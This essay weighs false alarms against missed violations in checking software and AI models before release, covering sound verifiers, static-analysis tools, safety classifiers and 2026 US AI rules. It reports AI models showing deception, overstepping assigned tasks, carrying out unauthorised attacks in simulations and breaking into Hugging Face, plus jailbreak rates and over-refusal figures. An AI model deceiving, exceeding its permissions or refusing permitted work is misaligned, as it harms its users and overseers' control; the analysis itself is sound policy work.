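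The regulator could also test only the systems that the verifier rejects. If the two checks' errors are independent, 382 of these 430 systems pass the test, and 10 of the 382 (2.6%) are unsafe. Releasing the 382 makes sense only if a missed violation is less than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, this sequence is better than the test alone, because the regulator releases the same 10 unsafe systems but withholds about 8 safe ones instead of 19.

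The answer also depends on how common unsafe systems are:

| Unsafe systems per 1,000 | Unsafe systems missed by the test | Extra safe systems withheld by the verifier | The verifier is better if $L/B$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 380 | 1,898 |
| 10 | 2 | 376 | 188 |
| 50 | 10 | 361 | 36 |
| 200 | 40 | 304 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 100 | 190 | 1.9 |

A strict check is worth more when unsafe systems are common. But an industry's good record can mislead a regulator into relaxing the check, since developers may be submitting few unsafe systems because they expect it to be strict.

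The choice also depends on how severe the violations are. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 systems control something dangerous, that five of these are unsafe, and that missing any one of the five would do as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. Missing any of the other 45 unsafe systems would do as much harm as five false alarms. Using the test on everything gives an expected loss of about $1{,}064B$, nearly all of it from the one grave violation the test misses on average. Using the verifier on everything gives $380B$. Using the verifier on the 100 dangerous systems and the test on the rest gives about $100B$. Aviation similarly assigns software to levels, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm.

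All these figures assume that a proof rules out the hazard. If the specification leaves something out, the verifier will also pass some unsafe systems. If it passes five of the original 50, the break-even ratio doubles to 72. If it passes ten, as many as the test does, the verifier is worse at any ratio.

### The case for requiring soundness

Some engineers would not risk missing more violations to reduce false alarms where the harm could be catastrophic. They would accept only evidence from sound methods, as DO-333 requires for formal analysis in avionics.

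Their best argument is that nobody knows the miss rate of most unsound checks. The comparison above assumed 20%, but a regulator with a real test would have to guess. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, contrasts a sound tool, which reports that there are definitely no defects, with an unsound one, which reports only that its best efforts found no more. When a missed violation does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, a small error in the assumed miss rate can reverse the decision.

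A strict requirement also changes what people build. Chapman admits that the first few months with a sound tool can be depressing, but programmers learn to write code that it can prove. If they cut the verifier's false alarms in the example from 40% to 10%, the break-even ratio would fall from 36 to 7.6. (Neural networks can adapt too, but certified training usually makes them less accurate.)

However, a sound check may not exist. Livshits and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoids deliberately unsound choices. Astrée comes close by specialising in one kind of control program. Nobody has a sound check for harmful behaviour by a frontier language model, so requiring one would prevent the release of every model.

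That would be a ban, which can be the right decision. In the example, withholding all 1,000 systems does less harm than relying on the test if a missed violation is more than about 93 times as harmful as a false alarm. But a regulator who wants this result should defend it as a ban, because developers can't meet the requirement by working harder on their evidence.

Chapman suggests a compromise for tools whose soundness nobody has proved. The vendor would publish a "soundness case" that lists the tool's assumptions, its past defects and how they were corrected, the mathematics behind it, and the absence of evidence against its soundness. Users can add evidence by continuing to look for the defects that the vendor says the tool excludes. If thorough reviews of 300 randomly chosen programs that the tool had cleared found no such defect, users could conclude from the zero-failure bound, with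 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of cleared programs have a defect that such reviews would catch.

### The case for weighing costs openly

The alternative is to estimate how bad each kind of error is and apply the threshold. Supporters can argue that every rule makes this trade-off anyway. A regulator who chooses the verifier in the example is treating a missed violation as worse than 36 false alarms. If the same regulator accepts the test for an equally dangerous product, at least one of the decisions is probably wrong, and nobody will notice without working out the ratio.

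Explicit weights can also be approximate. The regulator doesn't have to know whether a missed violation is as bad as 500 false alarms or 5,000, because the verifier is better in both cases.

The main objection is that developers supply many of the inputs and gain from the result. If a developer persuades the regulator that 1% of systems are unsafe instead of 5%, the break-even ratio rises from 36 to 188, which may be enough for the test to replace the verifier. For the most serious hazards, probability estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more, which changes the expected cost by the same factor.

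Using expected cost also assumes that enough small benefits can make up for a catastrophe. That is hard to accept when the harm is permanent and falls on people who never agreed to it, and easier when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risk.

These objections are good reasons to have an independent body choose the inputs, and to choose them cautiously. They don't show that a rule without numbers would be better, because whoever wrote it would be just as uncertain about the harm and could hide that uncertainty more easily.

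### The case for unsound tools that people will use

False alarms can lead to missed violations, because engineers may ignore a tool that raises too many. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes lessons from selling Coverity, a commercial bug finder with about 700 customers. Once more than 30% of its reports were false, people tended to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Users who distrusted the tool dismissed reports they didn't understand as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks, and usually preferred reducing false alarms to finding more bugs. For many years it gave up on checks for concurrency errors because they were too hard to explain to users.

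These percentages are shares of all reports, not of all safe systems, which makes them hard to meet. The test in the example rejects only 2% of safe systems, but 19 of its 59 rejections (32%) are false. Of the verifier's 430 rejections, 380 (88%) are false.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google allows no false alarms from a check that stops code from compiling, and up to 10% from one that comments during code review. A warning counts as an "effective false positive" if developers don't act on it, even if the bug is real. In 2009, Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the FindBugs tool. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Google later showed FindBugs warnings during code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

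False alarms also build up over time. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, observes that developers fix the real defects and tend to leave the code that triggers false alarms unchanged. Suppose a first analysis raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are false, and developers fix the other 80. If the next version of the code adds eight real alarms and two false ones, the list has 30 entries and 22 of them (73%) are false, although the tool is no worse than before. Coverity responded by recording which reports users had marked as false.

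Developers can find more errors with an unsound tool than with a sound one. Suppose a program has 100 errors. A sound analyser flags them all, along with 900 false alarms, and the developers investigate only 30% of the list, so they find about 30 errors. An unsound bug finder flags 60 of the errors and 15 false alarms, and the developers investigate 90% of its list, so they find about 54.

Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it is mostly sound but makes a few deliberate, well-identified exceptions. For example, a JavaScript analyser may assume that `eval`, a command that runs text as code, does nothing unless the analyser can determine what the text will be. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` could do almost anything, which usually makes the results too imprecise to be useful. Livshits and colleagues want researchers to declare such exceptions and measure their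 effects, because a claim to be "sound except for `eval`" is of little use if nearly every large JavaScript program uses `eval`. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* that these effects were poorly understood at the time.

Critics reply that customers reward the wrong thing. Software companies chose unsound tools, and Chapman asks whether that means the market is broken. Coverity's history partly supports this suspicion. A bug in its early research version made the tool ignore most uses of arrays, and it went unnoticed for more than nine months because users don't see the errors a tool misses. At one customer, developers had fixed about half of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600. The manager was furious, and some companies avoid upgrades so that their figures keep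 improving.

The 30% limit is also not fixed. *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) reports that some developer communities had come to accept high rates of false alarms.

The evidence for usable tools is strong when the aim is to find bugs but much weaker when the aim is to show that none remain, because the program in the example still has 46 errors after the developers finish with the bug finder. If they investigated every alarm from the sound analyser correctly, as Airbus set out to do with Astrée, they would find all 100 errors. A safety case that relies on a sound but noisy tool therefore has to show that someone had the time and skill to investigate its alarms.

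### How false alarms cause missed violations

The calculations so far treated the two error rates as separate, but false alarms can cause missed violations. Aircraft collision-avoidance alerts show two ways this can happen.

TCAS II, the standard system on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), above 20,000 feet it can issue an instruction when the aircraft are about 35 seconds from their closest approach. Just above 1,000 feet, the limit is 15 seconds, and closer to the ground it issues no instructions to climb or descend. Aircraft near airports routinely fly close together, so a 35-second limit there would produce many unnecessary alerts. The shorter limit reduces these alerts but gives pilots less time to react to a real threat.

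If designers leave the alerts too sensitive, pilots may stop trusting them. Suppose that one setting detects 99% of real threats, but with so many false alarms that pilots respond to only 80% of its alerts. A less sensitive setting detects 95%, and pilots respond to 95% of those. The first setting protects against 79% of threats and the second against 90%. (These rates are invented, and a real designer would have to measure how pilots respond.)

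People may also switch off a system that gives too many false alarms. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. A ground-based system could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the aviation authority had disabled its alerts across most of the area to stop nuisance alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report lists that decision among the contributing causes.

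The same thing could happen to the sound verifier. If overworked reviewers approved a fifth of its 430 rejections without checking them, they would release about 10 unsafe systems, as many as the test misses, and still withhold 304 safe ones. The verifier would then be worse than the test, however harmful a missed violation is.

### Who pays for each mistake

The threshold $B/(B+L)$ gives the best decision for society only if $B$ and $L$ include everyone's losses. A developer that withholds a safe model loses sales and may lose customers to rivals, but if it releases an unsafe one, other people bear much of the harm.

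Suppose that withholding a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, all borne by the developer, and that releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 100 units, of which the developer bears 5. Society should accept up to a 1% chance of a violation, but the developer does best by accepting up to 17%.

Competition widens the gap between society's threshold and the developer's. If customers can switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, society might lose only 0.5 units from a delay, while the developer might lose 3. The thresholds are then 0.5% for society and 37.5% for the developer. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that companies trailing in the race have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns, and that governments should decide which models are safe enough to release.

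Some false alarms also harm the public. If a useful medical or security tool is never released, the people it could have helped are harmed without knowing it. This matters for regulators because their incentives are often the reverse of a developer's. They can expect a public inquiry if they approve a dangerous system, but they rarely hear from the people who would have benefited from a safe system they delayed. Letting regulators decide removes the developer's bias but may replace it with excessive caution.

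### How OpenAI has made release decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

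OpenAI thus accepted a sure loss to avoid one that might never have happened. Jackson notes that OpenAI made the announcement just before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The loss was smaller than that of a whole model, though, because OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. A developer who can repair a rejected system has a lower $B$ and should accept less doubt.

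Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm. The tests found bad behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a failure to prove safety, but they don't show how often the model would have caused harm in use. Outsiders also can't infer OpenAI's threshold from a single decision. They would need to know how the models OpenAI did release scored on the same tests.

Withholding a model leaves people with the previous one, which increases the risk if the new model is safer. In this case the previous model was GPT-6 Astra. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the new model was more prone to deception than its predecessors, which supports OpenAI's decision to withhold it.

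Developers can also restrict a release instead of refusing it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release for extra testing, gave a limited set of organisations access first, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. If such limits cut the possible harm of a missed violation from 100 times that of a false alarm to 10 times, the acceptable probability of a violation rises from about 1% to about 9%. A limited release also produces evidence for the next decision, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

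The same trade-off arises before a model is finished. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back some larger training runs for longer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. A pause during training loses the developer computing time and delays the launch, but it doesn't take a working product away from anyone.

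### False refusals and missed attacks in safety classifiers

Labs also make this tradeoff millions of times a day, with automated classifiers that block harmful requests and responses. Blocking a harmless request is a false alarm, and letting a harmful response through is a missed violation.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published figures for both missed violations and false alarms in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without classifiers, compared with 4.4% against a model guarded by them. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests.

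Suppose that 100 in every million requests are attacks of this kind. The classifiers would stop about 82 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and would refuse about 3,800 harmless requests. They are worth using if a successful attack does more harm than about 47 false refusals. This standard is easy to meet if the attack could help someone make a weapon, but not if it produces a rude joke.

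Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of only 0.05% for a later system. If that system stopped the same share of attacks, the break-even ratio would fall to about 6. Readers learn little from the refusal rate or the share of attacks stopped alone, because a developer can improve either by letting the other get worse.

An average also doesn't show who gets refused. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would help review and patch code but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a security flaw, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Security teams use such programs to show that a flaw is real, so most of this rule's false alarms affect them. Giving vetted organisations wider access reduces these false alarms without opening the capability to everyone.

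### Which mistake each rule penalises

A rule's design determines what happens to a model that nobody has shown to be either safe or unsafe. The American arrangements and proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how they treat such a model.

An executive order in June rejected any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice.

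By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares them. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

| Measure | An undecided model | The mistake it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing (the June order) | Can go on sale | Missed violations, if the developer cooperates; the 30-day limit restrains delay |
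| Power to block a dangerous model (all three proposals) | Can go on sale unless the government acts or another rule applies | Missed violations that the government can demonstrate |
| Approval before release (Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act) | Has to wait | Missed violations, at the price of more false alarms |
| Liability for unintended actions against third parties (the draft SAFE AI Act) | The developer decides, subject to other rules | Missed violations, after the harm |

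If tests are inconclusive, a model can't be released when release requires approval, but it can when there is only a power to block it, even if the tests are identical. Requiring approval gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence, while a developer who faces only a power to block may be better off if nobody examines the model closely.

Liability instead raises the developer's share of $L$. In the earlier example, a developer who had to pay for all 100 units of harm would choose the same 1% threshold as society. But no company can pay more than it owns, so liability deters least when the potential harm is greatest. Liability also works only if someone traces the harm to the model. These limits strengthen the case for checks before release when a single failure could be catastrophic.

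A rule that requires only a document may penalise neither false alarms nor missed violations. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. To prevent this, someone outside the project needs the authority to reject the case and the expertise to know when to do so. OpenAI supports part of this idea in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and for government measures that change developers' incentives.

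None of the measures in the table penalizes a regulator for withholding a safe model. A deadline for each decision would limit the harm from this mistake, but a slow or understaffed regulator will miss violations if models go on sale automatically when time runs out, and will cause false alarms if applications fail automatically. A regulator could also publish how many models it held back and how many of those later proved safe, which would give the public some evidence about a mistake that usually stays hidden.
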